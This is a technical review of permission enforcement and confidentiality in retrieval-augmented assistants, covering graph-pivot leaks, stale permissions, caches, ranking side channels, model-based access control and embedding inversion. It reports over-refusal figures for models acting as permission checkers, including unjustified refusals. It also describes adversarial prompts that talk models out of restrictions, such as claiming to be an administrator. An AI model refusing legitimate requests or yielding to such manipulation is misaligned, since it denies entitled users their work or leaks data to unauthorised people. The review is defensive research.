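| | Filter before the search | Filter after the search | One index per role |
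|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Good if the tags are correct | Good if nothing else handles the candidates before the check | Strongest separation if the routing is correct |
| Speed | Fast in small stores; harder in large ones when few chunks are readable | Slow when few chunks are readable, because the system must fetch more | Fast for people with one role; several roles need several searches |
| Storage | One index plus tags | One index | 3.5 to 7 times a shared index in tests by Zhong and colleagues |
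| Answer quality | Full set of results, though large indexes may miss some good ones | Few or no results for people with narrow access | Full set of results |

For most organisations, filtering before the search and then checking the few results again seems the best default. Separate indexes are worth the trouble for small, especially sensitive collections that few people may open, such as medical letters. Publications on access control are little help in choosing between good designs, because 96 per cent of the 26 that Liu and colleagues found reported an improvement. Across their whole survey, researchers almost always tested their own defences.

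### Checking every step through a graph

Some systems also keep a knowledge graph, a network that links chunks to the people, companies and projects they mention. After the vector search, the software follows these links from the retrieved chunks to find related ones, which helps when an answer is spread over several documents.

This second step can bypass the permission check. Suppose the clerk's search returns a pay letter about an employee in Leeds. The letter links to the employee's name in the graph, and the name links to a medical letter. The filter approved the pay letter, but if nothing checks the medical letter, the software adds it to the prompt. This can happen without an attack, even when the clerk asks an ordinary question.

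In *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, Thornton (2026) measured how often this happens. The main test used 1,000 invented documents from four departments and a user in engineering with a middle level of clearance. Vector search with a permission filter leaked nothing. When Thornton added graph retrieval without a second check, 334 of 350 ordinary questions brought in at least one unauthorised item. On average, 16 of the roughly 110 items in the prompt were unauthorised.

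Real documents gave lower but still worrying figures:

| Collection | Questions that brought in unauthorised items | Average unauthorised items per question |
|---|---|---|
| Invented company documents | 95% | 16 |
| 50,000 emails from the energy company Enron | 70% | 7.1 |
| Annual reports from 20 companies | 9% | 0.4 |

Thornton assigned the permissions in all three collections, so the percentages do not predict the rate in a real company, but they are useful for comparing the collections. Leakage was highest where documents from different departments mentioned many of the same things. Colleagues' names were the most common type of recognised link in the invented documents, but in about half of the leaking questions the link was a date, a sum of money, a generic term or something else. Deleting a few well-known names from the graph would therefore not solve the problem. A better embedding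 model slightly increased leakage, probably because it found more relevant chunks, which led to more links.

In every case, the first unauthorised item was two steps from a permitted chunk. The first step led to a shared name or term, and the second led to someone else's document. Names and terms in such graphs usually have no permissions of their own, because documents from several departments mention them.

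The remedy is to check permissions again for everything the software reaches through the graph. In Thornton's tests, this removed all measured leakage from the three collections and added less than a millisecond per query. The check still worked when Thornton randomly mislabelled the sensitivity of up to 5 per cent of items, mainly because the department labels remained correct. Liu and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that such defences are vulnerable when 5 to 10 per cent of labels are wrong, which does not match Thornton's published results.

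The check cut the prompt from about 110 items to about 56. It removed far more than the 16 unauthorised items because it also removed every name and term without a department label. Thornton accepts the criticism that this is much like switching off that part of the graph. Thornton proposes, but did not test, a finer method that would label each name with all the departments that mention it, let the software pass through names the user's department shares, and check every document the software reaches.

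Thornton's software checked permissions only after the graph search had finished. In a graph with longer paths, it is safer to check at each step. Otherwise the software could pass through a disciplinary file closed to the clerk and reach a pay letter that the clerk may read. The letter would pass a final check, but its appearance in the results could still suggest a connection that only the disciplinary file records. Xu and colleagues class Thornton's paper mainly as a defence, which seems right given how simple the remedy is. But real companies have more complicated permissions than departments and four levels of sensitivity, so the same perfect result may not hold there.

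### Permissions that have gone out of date

*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) points out that filters and separate indexes need permission information during retrieval. Most designs copy permissions from the original system into the index, where they can become outdated.

If the company updates the copy at 2 a.m. each day, an employee who leaves payroll at 9 a.m. will keep a payroll clerk's access through the index for another 17 hours. The company can shorten this gap by sending each change to the index as it happens, but it still needs regular full comparisons to catch any that get lost. It does not need to compute new embeddings, because changing a permission does not change a chunk's meaning. *Accurate and Efficient Metadata Filtering in Pinecone’s Serverless Vector Database* (Ingber and Liberty, 2025) describes a setting in which tags can change independently of the vector index.

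The application can also query the original permission system for current information. OpenFGA's guide describes a second method, in which the application requests a list of everything the person may read and compares it with the candidates. The same list could be used as a filter before the search. This works well for 500 documents, but if the person may read several hundred thousand, the list could be slow to produce and awkward to send with every question.

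A more practical solution is to filter with the copied permissions and then check the five results against the current ones. If 1 per cent of the copied permissions wrongly allowed access, and the errors were spread evenly, the second check would remove at least one of the five results in about 5 per cent of questions. The clerk would usually still get four or five chunks, whereas with post-filtering alone the clerk may get none. The outdated filter will still inconvenience people who have just gained access, because it hides the newly available records before the second check runs, but this does not leak anything.

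Missing permissions are more dangerous than late ones if the system treats an unlabelled chunk as open to everyone. Liu and colleagues tested this with 192 documents. A filter before retrieval blocked unauthorised documents while the labels were complete. When 12.5 per cent of labels were missing and the system let unlabelled documents through, it again copied protected text word for word, at rates of 9.4 to 12.5 per cent. Hiding any chunk without a label is safer. At the invented company, the same share of missing labels would then hide 1,250 chunks from everybody. Staff would probably complain quickly about missing records, but a leak could go unnoticed for months.

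Deleted records can also remain in the index. Some vector databases mark an embedding as deleted and skip it in searches, but don't erase it until they rebuild the index. Liu and colleagues cite experiments that recovered text from such embeddings. Users cannot reach them through search, but someone who copies the database can. The company should ask its supplier when the database erases deleted embeddings, especially if it has promised an employee that a record is gone.

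### Shared caches and old conversations

A cache stores results so that the system does not have to repeat work, which can save a good deal of money if many people ask the same questions. However, a system that finds a stored answer may never run the search, and can therefore skip every check described so far.

Suppose an HR adviser asks who in Leeds is on reduced pay and why, and receives an answer that includes medical reasons. A payroll clerk then asks the same question. If the cache matches questions by wording alone, the clerk gets the adviser's answer. Some caches also match questions with similar meanings, which makes such leaks more likely.

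The simplest protection is to reuse a cached answer only for people with exactly the same permissions. With 24 roles, this could split one cache into 24 smaller ones, each saving less work. Alternatively, the system can list the chunks behind each answer and reuse the answer only if the new person may currently read all of them, which is the same rule as for a summary of several documents. This allows more reuse but requires a permission check for each chunk. Answers about named employees are probably better left out of any shared cache. Caching saves the most work on common questions about holidays or expenses, where the sources are usually open to everyone.

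Cached search results need the same care because they may contain the original chunks. A cache of question embeddings is less risky because it contains no records, although a question can be confidential too.

Conversation histories cause a similar problem over a longer period. To answer a follow-up question, an assistant usually resends earlier messages to the model, sometimes with the chunks it retrieved for them. If the clerk moves from Leeds to Bristol and reopens an old conversation, the model may answer from Leeds pay records without a new search. The permission filter would not prevent this, because it checks only new searches.

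The system could store only references to the chunks and retrieve them again each time the conversation continues, checking current permissions. The earlier answers would still contain information from Leeds, so the company also has to decide how long to keep them and whether a change of job should close old conversations. The clerk has already read those answers, but could copy or search them later if they remain available.

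A shared conversation needs a stricter rule. If the HR adviser invites the clerk into a discussion, the earlier messages could contain medical details that only the adviser is allowed to read. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* works out the permitted audience from the identities of the people present and checks the exact text sent to the model each time. It cites an earlier test of a similar rule, in which no forbidden item reached the model in 79 invented scenarios. This is encouraging evidence that the rule can work, but the scenarios cannot cover all the ways people share, forward and reopen conversations.

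### Rankings that reveal hidden documents

Restricted documents can still affect the ranking of search results even after filtering removes them all. This happens mainly in keyword search, which many RAG systems combine with vector search.

Keyword search gives rare words more weight than common ones. A standard formula sets a word's weight to the natural logarithm of *N* ÷ *d*, where *N* is the number of chunks in the store and *d* is the number that contain the word. Suppose the company's store has 10,000 chunks, and the clerk may read only one that contains "redundancy". If no other chunk contains the word, its weight is ln(10,000), or about 9.2. If 39 hidden chunks also contain it, the weight falls to ln(250), or about 5.5. The hidden chunks therefore lower the score of the chunk the clerk may read, and a person who can see that score could work out that the company is writing about redundancies.

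Büttcher and Clarke described this kind of leak in 2005, in work on file search for computers with several users. In 2017, Wang, Grubbs and colleagues used it to build working attacks on search indexes shared by many customers. An attacker needs only an ordinary account and a way to observe scores or rankings. The attack reveals which words occur in hidden documents and roughly how often, but not the full text. Even one word may reveal that a company is planning redundancies or an acquisition.

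Filtering before the search may not prevent the leak, because the search engine may still count words across the whole index. Separate indexes prevent it if everyone who uses an index is allowed to read everything in it. The engine could also count words only in the documents the person is allowed to read, but it would then have to recalculate the weights for each set of permissions. Hiding the scores makes the leak harder to exploit, though the order of the results can still reveal some information about restricted documents.

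Vector search is less exposed because the similarity between a question and a chunk depends only on their two embeddings, so adding a hidden document does not change a readable one's score. But the problem can return if the software later adjusts the scores by comparing all candidates, including restricted ones. Most RAG systems show people a written answer and perhaps a list of sources, which gives them less to measure than a traditional search page does.

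The number of results can also reveal information about restricted records. If the system retrieves ten results and then filters out all but two, the person can infer that eight of the ten nearest matches are restricted. Someone who asked about redundancies in Bristol would then have good reason to think that files on the subject exist. Filtering before the search avoids this, because restricted chunks do not take up any of the ten places.

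Error messages can also reveal private information. Chen and Taipalus's system tells people when their role does not allow them to see a type of information. That is helpful and harmless when a patient asks about treatments in general. But if the clerk asked about a named colleague's disciplinary record, "access denied" could confirm that the record exists. For questions about individuals, the company should give the same reply whether it has no record or has one that the clerk may not read.

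## Asking the language model to respect permissions

Retrieval filters keep restricted records out of the prompt. A company could instead include those records, tell the model who is asking, and rely on it to leave out whatever that person isn't allowed to know. In the running example, the model would receive the full pay letter, including the diagnosis, along with a note that the user is a payroll clerk. It would then have to report the pay reduction without giving the medical reason.

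Even if the model always withholds the diagnosis from people without permission to see it, the diagnosis has still reached the model's provider and perhaps the logs. The model may also respond differently when someone rewords a request, whereas a filter that looks up an access control list gives the same result every time.

### What a document filter cannot express

Supporters of this approach argue that some permissions depend on what a text means. In *Contextual Candour*, Srivastav, Pape and colleagues (2026) give the example of a passage that mentions both public revenue growth and a confidential acquisition. A document filter can handle such a passage, like the pay letter with its diagnosis, only if someone splits it first. Srivastav and colleagues consider this infeasible for an organisation with millions of documents.

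Permissions can also depend on combinations of facts. Suppose the payroll clerk is allowed to see that a colleague went on reduced pay in March and to see an office calendar that shows the colleague's hospital appointments. An answer that connects the two suggests an illness. An access control list covers one record at a time, so it cannot give someone access to both facts while blocking an answer that connects them.

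Some people may be allowed to know only a vaguer version of a restricted fact. For example, an intern might be allowed to learn that the company was profitable but not that its revenue was $42.5 million. Something still has to read the exact figure to produce the vague statement. The company could write such statements in advance and give them their own permissions, but only for questions it can foresee.

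Document filters do have these gaps. The argument about combinations seems the strongest, but it has the least evidence. In the enterprise test that Srivastav and colleagues built, nobody can infer the restricted facts from the permitted ones, so the test does not show whether a model would avoid combining permitted facts that together reveal a restricted one.

### Four ways to make a model follow permissions

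The simplest way to ask a language model to respect permissions is to put the user's role and the access rules in the prompt. This needs no model training, and the company can change the rules at any time.

One call to a model can draft an answer or a database query, and a second call can compare the draft with the user's permissions before the system releases the answer or runs the query.

The company can also fine-tune the model to respond differently to users with different roles. Alternatively, it can train adapters, which are small sets of additional weights attached to an otherwise unchanged model, and load only those that match the user's permissions.

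The fourth method changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. While the model generates an answer, software shifts these numbers towards values typical of permitted answers.

Steering activations requires access to the model's internals, so a company generally has to run an open model itself. To train a model, a company must either do the same or use a provider that offers training. The invented company rents a general model, so it would probably have to choose between the first two methods.

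### Refusing questions about a database

In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would answer authorised users and refuse others, which they call role-conditioned refusal. They used text-to-SQL, where a model translates an ordinary question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A SQL query names the tables and columns it uses, so software can determine exactly whether a role may run it.

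Adding permissions to two public collections, Spider and BIRD, produced 233 databases and about 55,000 questions paired with roles. Each database had four roles. The first could read everything, the second only some tables, the third all tables but only some columns, and the fourth very little. For example, a role that could open the student table but not its email column was not allowed to ask for students' email addresses.

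Klisura and colleagues compared three strategies. In the first, one model read the rules and either wrote the query or refused. In the second, one model wrote the query without seeing the rules, and GPT-4o-mini then checked it against them. The third used a small model fine-tuned on Spider with examples of permitted and forbidden questions. The table gives results for prompts without worked examples.

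| Strategy | Spider: forbidden requests refused | Spider: refusals that were justified | BIRD: forbidden requests refused | BIRD: refusals that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini in one step | 71% | 91% | 76% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini with a second check | 86% | 89% | 95% | 78% |
| Mistral-7B after fine-tuning | 93% | 94% | 81% | 56% |

The second check clearly helped, but on Spider it still let through about one forbidden request in seven. Fine-tuning worked best on the kind of database the model had trained on and much less well on BIRD, where nearly half of the model's refusals were unjustified. A company whose databases differ from the training examples should expect results closer to those on BIRD.

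The choice of checker shows the trade-off between leakage and over-refusal. When Mistral-7B replaced GPT-4o-mini as the checker on Spider, the system refused 95 per cent of forbidden requests, but only 52 per cent of its refusals were justified. If about half the questions were forbidden, a system that refused everything would do almost as well. A leakage rate therefore means little unless we also know how many legitimate questions the system refused in the same test.

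Longer rules made every strategy less reliable. For the two-step system on BIRD, the F1 score, which combines the two percentages in the table, fell from 0.90 with policies of about 2,700 characters to 0.69 with policies of about 22,700. Klisura and colleagues report that leakage rose from 5.5 to 33 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with their report that the system refused 97 per cent of forbidden requests under the long policies. The figures are consistent if the 33 per cent is a share of all questions and either it includes wrongful refusals or the 97 per cent refers to permitted requests. In both cases the system handled about a third of the questions incorrectly, but it is unclear whether most of the errors were leaks or needless refusals. The percentages in the table may be ambiguous in the same way.

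Smaller models sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then produced the forbidden query anyway. Models also allowed queries on a restricted column because the user had access to the table containing it.

A real database doesn't need to rely on a language model to enforce access rules, because its own permissions or the software that supplied the correct answers in the test could do so. Text-to-SQL is useful here mainly because mistakes are easy to count. Klisura and colleagues conclude that sensitive systems need external checks as well as a model that understands permissions.

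They also ran GPT-4o-mini on OrgAccess, a benchmark in which a model reads an employee's role and permissions and decides whether to grant a request in full, in part or not at all. Over-refusal was the bigger problem here. On the medium and hard questions, the one-step version scored an F1 of zero for full access, so it almost never granted full access when it should have. Adding a second step raised the F1 only to 0.09 on the medium questions and 0.075 on the hard ones.

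### Answering with less detail

Refusing to answer doesn't work well for mixed records, because the clerk should still learn about the pay reduction. Srivastav and colleagues tested models on the harder task of sharing only the permitted facts, giving them a full record, the user's role and a question in each prompt. The enterprise records were invented and had eight levels of sensitivity, from public descriptions to board decisions. The clinical records came from an existing collection of medical notes. Another model judged whether each answer revealed a restricted fact, even in paraphrase or as an approximate number.

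| Method | Enterprise answers that leaked | Clinical answers that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-14B with rules in the prompt | 46.5% | 58.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B fine-tuned to answer fully or refuse | 55.7% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.1 with rules in the prompt | 17.9% | 27.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B trained to adjust its detail | 6.3% | 9.7% |

These averages include executives and medical staff, who are allowed to see everything, so no answer to them can be a leak. Without them, GPT-5.1's rates would be about 24 and 40 per cent, and those of the best Qwen version about 8 and 15 per cent.

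That version learned by trial and error. It wrote several answers to each question, and a scoring system rewarded detail that suited the role and penalised restricted facts. The low leakage does not seem to come from excessive caution. About 95 per cent of its answers were consistent with the records, and when neither it nor a simpler method leaked restricted facts, a judge preferred its answers to the simpler method's about half the time or more.

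In one published sample answer, the model reveals restricted information while refusing a request. A member of the support staff, who may not see diagnostic information, asks about a patient's test results. The model declines to give them but mentions that the tests were meant to evaluate a possible brain tumour. A similar answer about the person on reduced pay at the invented company would also have disclosed confidential information.

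For the Qwen model that had only rules in its prompt, limiting answers to 50 words cut leakage from 46.5 to 23.9 per cent and slightly improved accuracy. The limit adds almost no expense, so any company that relies on a prompt should probably try it. Having GPT-5.1 filter the same model's longer answers cut leakage more, to 10.4 per cent, but required another model call.

The training method has practical limits too. The roles in the tests were ranked, and each could see everything the role below it could. Payroll clerks in Leeds and Bristol can't be ranked this way, because neither may see the other's files. The model also learned one fixed policy, so the company might have to retrain it after adding a role or reclassifying information.

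### Separate adapters for separate permissions

In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) propose three training methods that keep departments' data apart by adding a small number of weights for each domain, a group of records that require the same credentials. They test the methods on five public datasets and introduce a measure called access advantage to check whether the separation works. One version uses membership inference, working out whether a particular record was in the training data, and the other compares how useful the model's answers are.

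*AC-LoRA* keeps a separate adapter for each permissioned dataset and chooses adapters by the user's permissions and each adapter's similarity to the question. Access is therefore decided outside the model. If the Leeds clerk's request never loads the adapter trained on disciplinary files, the model answers without anything that adapter learned from them. This protects the files much better than training one model on all of them and relying on it to withhold some.

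However, adapters have the same problems with mixed permissions and deleted records as fine-tuning. Klisura and colleagues also point out that domains such as finance and healthcare are much broader than the roles within them. With 24 roles, the invented company could have to maintain dozens of adapters to protect a fairly small store.

*sudoLLM*, by Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, subtly changes each query depending on the user and trains the model to give sensitive information only when those changes indicate an authorised person. One model can serve everyone, but it contains the restricted knowledge, so protection again depends on how the model behaves.

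### Steering the model's activations

When a model processes the same question under different permissions, its activations form distinguishable clusters. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use these clusters to control access without further training. They first average the activations for each of five departments, such as HR and finance. When a user asks a question, the software measures how far its activations lie from the average for the user's department. It leaves close ones alone, refuses to answer if they are very far away, and steers those in between:

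new activation = *h* + *α*(*c*<sub>own</sub> − *h*) − *β* Σ(*c*<sub>other</sub> − *h*)

Here *h* is the current activation, *c*<sub>own</sub> is the average for the user's department, and the sum covers every department the user cannot access. Zhang and colleagues set *α* to 0.6 and *β* to 0.02. Suppose the activation were a single number instead of thousands, with *h* at 5, *c*<sub>own</sub> at 10 and the average for one inaccessible department at 0. The first term adds 3 and the second adds 0.1, so the activation moves to 8.1.

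The method reduced violation rates to between 0.005 and 0.009 on Llama3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7B, and answers took 10 to 25 per cent longer. The tests used 11,000 invented company questions, some of which were set aside for building the averages.

Some of the same researchers developed a trained version, *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), and tested it on medical-system records with four permission levels. They found that the effect of permissions on activations was concentrated in a few directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 13 of 3,584 directions accounted for 80 per cent of the effect. PERMIT learns 32 directions and a separate adjustment for each permission level, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

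| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: answers that leaked | Llama 3.1 8B: F1 for permitted details | Qwen2.5-7B: answers that leaked | Qwen2.5-7B: F1 for permitted details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 0.83 | 42.2% | 0.54 |
| ControlNet, an earlier steering method | 1.0% | 0.62 | 17.7% | 0.62 |
| Permit | 0.0% | 0.83 | 2.5% | 0.80 |

ControlNet reduced leakage on Llama mostly by sacrificing permitted information, whereas Permit kept almost all of it. Weaker steering left noticeable leakage, and much stronger steering also suppressed permitted details. When users tried to talk Llama out of its restrictions, for instance by claiming to be administrators, Permit's leakage rose to 1 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for rules in the prompt.

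### Why a large reduction is not a guarantee

Zhang and colleagues report that their method cut violations by up to 86.5 per cent compared with a prompt that contained no permission rules. That figure is for Gemma, which had the best result of the three models. Its violation rate fell from 0.036 to 0.005. Compared with a prompt that did contain the rules, the method cut violations by about 85 per cent for Gemma, 67 per cent for Llama and 50 per cent for Qwen.

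The rate measures how often restricted terms appear in the text, adjusted for scale, so 0.005 does not mean that one answer in 200 leaked. An answer could also disclose a secret without using any of the listed terms, and the rate would not count it.

Permit's measured leak rate of zero has a similar weakness, because Sun and colleagues counted a leak only when an answer contained matching text from a forbidden field. In the clinical test by Srivastav and colleagues, 72 per cent of the best Qwen version's remaining leaks were approximations, and a text match would probably miss many of them. A finite test that finds no leaks also cannot show that the true leak rate is zero.

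Deliberate attempts are a greater concern. Even with activation steering, 8 to 10 per cent of the adversarial prompts that Zhang and colleagues tested succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 9 per cent chance, an employee who tried ten times would have about a 61 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but an employee can keep rewording a question while the account stays open.

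Leaks would also add up in ordinary use. At the 6.3 per cent leakage rate of the best enterprise result, 200 questions a day about mixed records would produce about 13 leaks a day. That might be tolerable for draft marketing plans but not for diagnoses. Sun and colleagues say that Permit offers no formal security guarantee and should strengthen rather than replace existing access controls. The same seems true of all four methods. The invented company should filter its records first and use the model's judgement only for details inside records that the person may already open.

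### Older models and newer tests

Most of these results come from models that are now old or small. Klisura and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and both steering papers used models with 7 or 8 billion. Their exact failure rates are a poor guide to how the best current models behave. The tests by Srivastav and colleagues are from October 2026, but they used GPT-5.1, which dates from November 2025, and developers have released stronger models since. GPT-5.1 leaked far less than Qwen-2.5-14B with the same instructions, so current models may well leak even less.

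Newer tests also cover agents, which look up records and take actions for a user. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a task in which an agent replies in a chat channel shared by two customers and must not reveal anything about either customer to the other. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) also records what an agent reads. In its example, an agent preparing a payment fetches the payment policy and a confidential record at the same time, before establishing that it may see the record. A test that checks only the final answer could miss this premature access. Checking what a system reads as well as what it answers is a useful standard for question answering too.

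## Stored embeddings and encryption that preserves distances

Permission filters and careful models only restrict people who use the question-answering system. The index's host and anyone who steals the database can bypass both because they have the stored data. If the invented company encrypted its chunks but not their embeddings, the host could still read 10,000 lists of numbers. The chunks would then stay confidential only if nobody could turn those numbers back into text.

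### Recovering text from an embedding

A text can be reconstructed from its embedding, though many organisations have assumed it can't because an embedding represents the text's meaning and seems to discard its wording. In 2023, Morris and colleagues demonstrated the reconstruction with vec2text, a set of trained models. In their best test, they recovered 92 per cent of 32-token passages (roughly two dozen words each) exactly.

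In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the main experiments with the original trained models and got similar results. They even recovered some password-like strings, which have little meaning for an embedding to represent. They also found that the attack is sensitive to text length and easily loses accuracy.

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained the same kind of attack on two newer commercial embedding models and an older open one. They tested 800 texts from each of five categories and counted how many the attack reproduced exactly, ignoring capitalization and stray spaces.

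| Kind of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base (open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased general instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of program code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

These percentages are weak evidence about medical records. The health-related texts were chatbot requests that contained words such as "symptom" or "hospital", and none were clinical notes. Many may have begun with stock phrases like "What are the symptoms of", which are easy to guess. Every text was 60 to 80 characters long, much shorter than a typical chunk. Elaasar and Lopes also trained each attack only once, so another run could give different figures.

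Counting only exact matches can understate the harm, because a reconstruction with one wrong word may still reveal a secret. For ordinary prose, the reconstructions scored at least 87 out of 100 for similarity in meaning. But Elaasar and Lopes did not check how often the attack recovered names, numbers or other sensitive details, which matters because a reconstructed payroll letter would do much less damage if the name were wrong.

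The tests are probably most relevant to question embeddings. The question "Who in the Leeds office is on reduced pay this month, and why?" has 62 characters, which is within the tested range. A company that protects its stored chunks but leaves question embeddings unprotected in a log or cache may be exposing the texts that are easiest to recover.

### What an attacker needs

Elaasar and Lopes assume an attacker who has obtained the embeddings, knows which model produced them and can send that model other texts. The attacker also needs a trained inversion model. Training one for OpenAI's embeddings took about 62 hours on five high-end graphics cards, which a well-funded attacker could afford.

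Some later attacks require less. In *Embedding Inference Attack*, Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) compared published methods and found that all require either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. One method needs no training in advance. Another works without access to the model if the attacker has a small set of leaked pairs, but its results are much weaker. In one test they cite, the overlap between its reconstructions and the original texts scored 0.22 out of 1.

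Keeping the name of its embedding model secret probably wouldn't help the company much. In Elaasar and Lopes's tests, OpenAI's embeddings had 1,536 numbers, Mistral's 1,024 and GTR-base's 768, so length alone can narrow the choice. Raelijohn and colleagues identified the model behind a search system just from the documents it returned. Their method assumes a public document collection, so it would not work directly on the company's private store. However, suppliers often publish which models they offer.

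Ordinary employees who use the assistant never get access to the embeddings, but the index's host and anyone who steals the database do. If the company uses a popular commercial model, the host or thief can also buy access to that model.

### Disk encryption and searchable encryption

Database vendors often advertise encryption "at rest", meaning that the software encrypts data when writing it to disk. This protects the data on a stolen disk or backup unless the thief also has the key. To run a search, however, the server decrypts the embeddings and loads them into memory, where anyone who controls the server can read them.

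Kermarrec, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Benchmark for Privacy-preserving Vector Search*, point out that an ordinary search service can read the question's embedding and usually the stored ones too. Searchable encryption prevents this by letting the server compare encrypted embeddings without the key. A buyer offered an "encrypted" vector index should therefore ask whether the server decrypts it to search.

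With either method, it matters where the key is stored. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) tested a defence that rotates all embeddings with a secret matrix, which leaves the distances between them unchanged. The test used 500 embeddings that a database had marked as deleted but not erased. Reconstructions from the rotated embeddings overlapped little with the original texts, scoring 0.073 out of 1. An attacker who could read the server's configuration files could find the matrix and reverse the rotation. The score then rose to 0.215, about the same as the 0.207 for unprotected embeddings.

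The invented company avoids this weakness by keeping its key on the application server, away from the index's host. *Ghost Vectors* also recommends encrypting stored embeddings with a key that the company periodically replaces and destroys. Nobody can then decrypt old copies of deleted embeddings, even if the database has not erased them.

### Scaling embeddings and adding noise

Distance-comparison-preserving encryption (DCPE) is a form of searchable encryption that approximately keeps the order of distances between embeddings. Fuchsbauer, Ghosal and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Distance-Comparison-Preserving Symmetric Encryption*, introduced it with a scheme called Scale-and-Perturb. The company's software multiplies every number in an embedding *e* by a secret factor *s*, then adds a list of small numbers called noise:

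encrypted embedding = *s* × *e* + noise

A secret key determines the noise, so the company can recompute the noise and subtract it to decrypt the embedding. The noise moves the scaled embedding by at most *s* × *β* ÷ 4. The company chooses *β*, and a larger value means more noise. The company encrypts each question the same way, and the server then looks for the nearest encrypted embeddings as it would in an ordinary index.

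Suppose *s* is 10 and *β* is 0.2, so the noise can move each embedding by at most 0.5. A distance depends on two embeddings, the question's and the chunk's, so it can change by at most 1. If one chunk is 0.5 from the question and another is 0.9, scaling turns these distances into 5 and 9. After the noise, the first is between 4 and 6 and the second between 8 and 10, so the first chunk stays closer. But if the second chunk had been 0.6 away, its encrypted distance would be between 5 and 7, which overlaps the first chunk's range, so the second chunk could appear closer.

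The encryption always preserves the order of two distances if their true values differ by more than *β*. Scaling turns a difference *g* into *s* × *g*, and the noise can reduce this difference by at most *s* × *β*.

This is a worst case, and real searches usually do much better. The noise points in a random direction, which in a space with 768 dimensions is almost at right angles to the line between any two embeddings. It therefore lengthens most distances slightly and by similar amounts. In the example, true distances of 0.5 and 0.6 would become about 5.05 and 6.04, and each would almost always be within 0.1 of that value, so the swap is possible but extremely unlikely. The noise mainly reorders chunks whose distances are nearly equal, and a large store has many such chunks.

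### What DCPE costs

Kermarrec and colleagues tested DCPE on 8.8 million web passages. At the same recall, search with DCPE answered about 53 questions a second and ordinary search answered 49, so encryption had no noticeable effect on speed. They tested DCPE without noise, but noise does not slow the search because the server does the same work with or without it.

Noise makes the search less accurate. On average, the search found 93 per cent of the ten nearest passages with *β* at 0, 82 per cent with *β* at 0.5, and 70 per cent with *β* at 1. If the search missed the only passage that answered the question, the model would have to respond without it.

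The encrypted embeddings for 100,000 passages took up 614 megabytes, twice the originals' 307, because the software stored each number with greater precision. At the same rate, the company's 10,000 chunks would need about 61 megabytes. For a small store, the choice of *β* matters far more than speed or storage.

The best value of *β* depends on the embedding model and the document collection, so the company should compare the search results for its own typical questions with and without encryption before choosing a value. IronCore Labs, which sells a product based on DCPE, tells customers in its documentation, *How It Works*, to balance security against accuracy and offers to help them choose.

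### What the noise protects

Multiplying by *s* provides little protection by itself. Most embeddings have length 1, so anyone can remove the secret factor by rescaling the encrypted embeddings to that length. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) says this step makes a defence based only on scaling useless in practice. In the example above, rescaling would leave an embedding of length 1 with noise of about 0.05, whatever the value of *s*.

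Seputis and colleagues found that adding noise to embeddings reduced how much text vec2text recovered, as did quantisation, which stores each number with less precision. Quantisation was simpler to apply and kept the search accurate. However, they used attack models that Morris and colleagues had trained on unmodified embeddings. An attacker who trained a new model on noisy or quantised embeddings might recover more.

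IronCore Labs also rearranges the numbers in every embedding into a secret order. If all embeddings under one key use the same order, the distances between them do not change, but an ordinary inversion model no longer receives the numbers in the positions it was trained on.

Fuchsbauer and colleagues proved that their scheme resists a form of membership inference against the stored embeddings. They also proved that it resists attacks based on how often similar values occur, but this second proof assumes that the embeddings are independent and normally distributed. Embeddings of company records probably do not fit this assumption well, because they cluster around subjects such as pay and absence.

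None of these proofs shows that the distances are secret. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Range Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026), which uses DCPE in its design, states that DCPE hides neither the distances between encrypted embeddings nor their approximate order. The server needs this information to search.

### What the host can learn from distances

The host can see which chunks lie close together, even before anyone asks a question. Kermarrec and colleagues say that if the host knows or guesses the embedding model, it can compare these clusters with embeddings of public texts and label them by topic. At the invented company, the host might find that one cluster is about pay and another about disciplinary matters without reading either.

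DCPE adds fresh noise to each question, so a host that sees many questions about the same subject can average out the noise. Kermarrec and colleagues therefore say that DCPE's protection weakens as the host observes more searches. They consider it useful mainly when only the documents' contents are sensitive.

The risk is even greater when an attacker has pairs of original and encrypted embeddings. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* tested DCPE and several related methods on embeddings from three models. With a few hundred such pairs, an attacker could recover other original embeddings encrypted in the same way, and could then try to turn them back into text.

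A host that sees only encrypted data does not have such pairs, so the attack assumes that a user helps the host or that it gets them in some other way. For example, a company's staff handbook, split into 200 chunks, might also be on its public website. Anyone can compute the handbook's original embeddings, so if the host can work out which encrypted entries belong to the handbook, it has 200 pairs. The company could reduce this risk by keeping public documents in a separate, unencrypted index.

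Separate keys for different groups of records also limit the damage, because pairs from one group do not directly reveal another. IronCore Labs uses different secrets for each customer of a shared service. But *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* found that separate keys can reveal which group an encrypted embedding belongs to. If the company used one key for payroll and another for medical letters, it should assume that the host could tell them apart.

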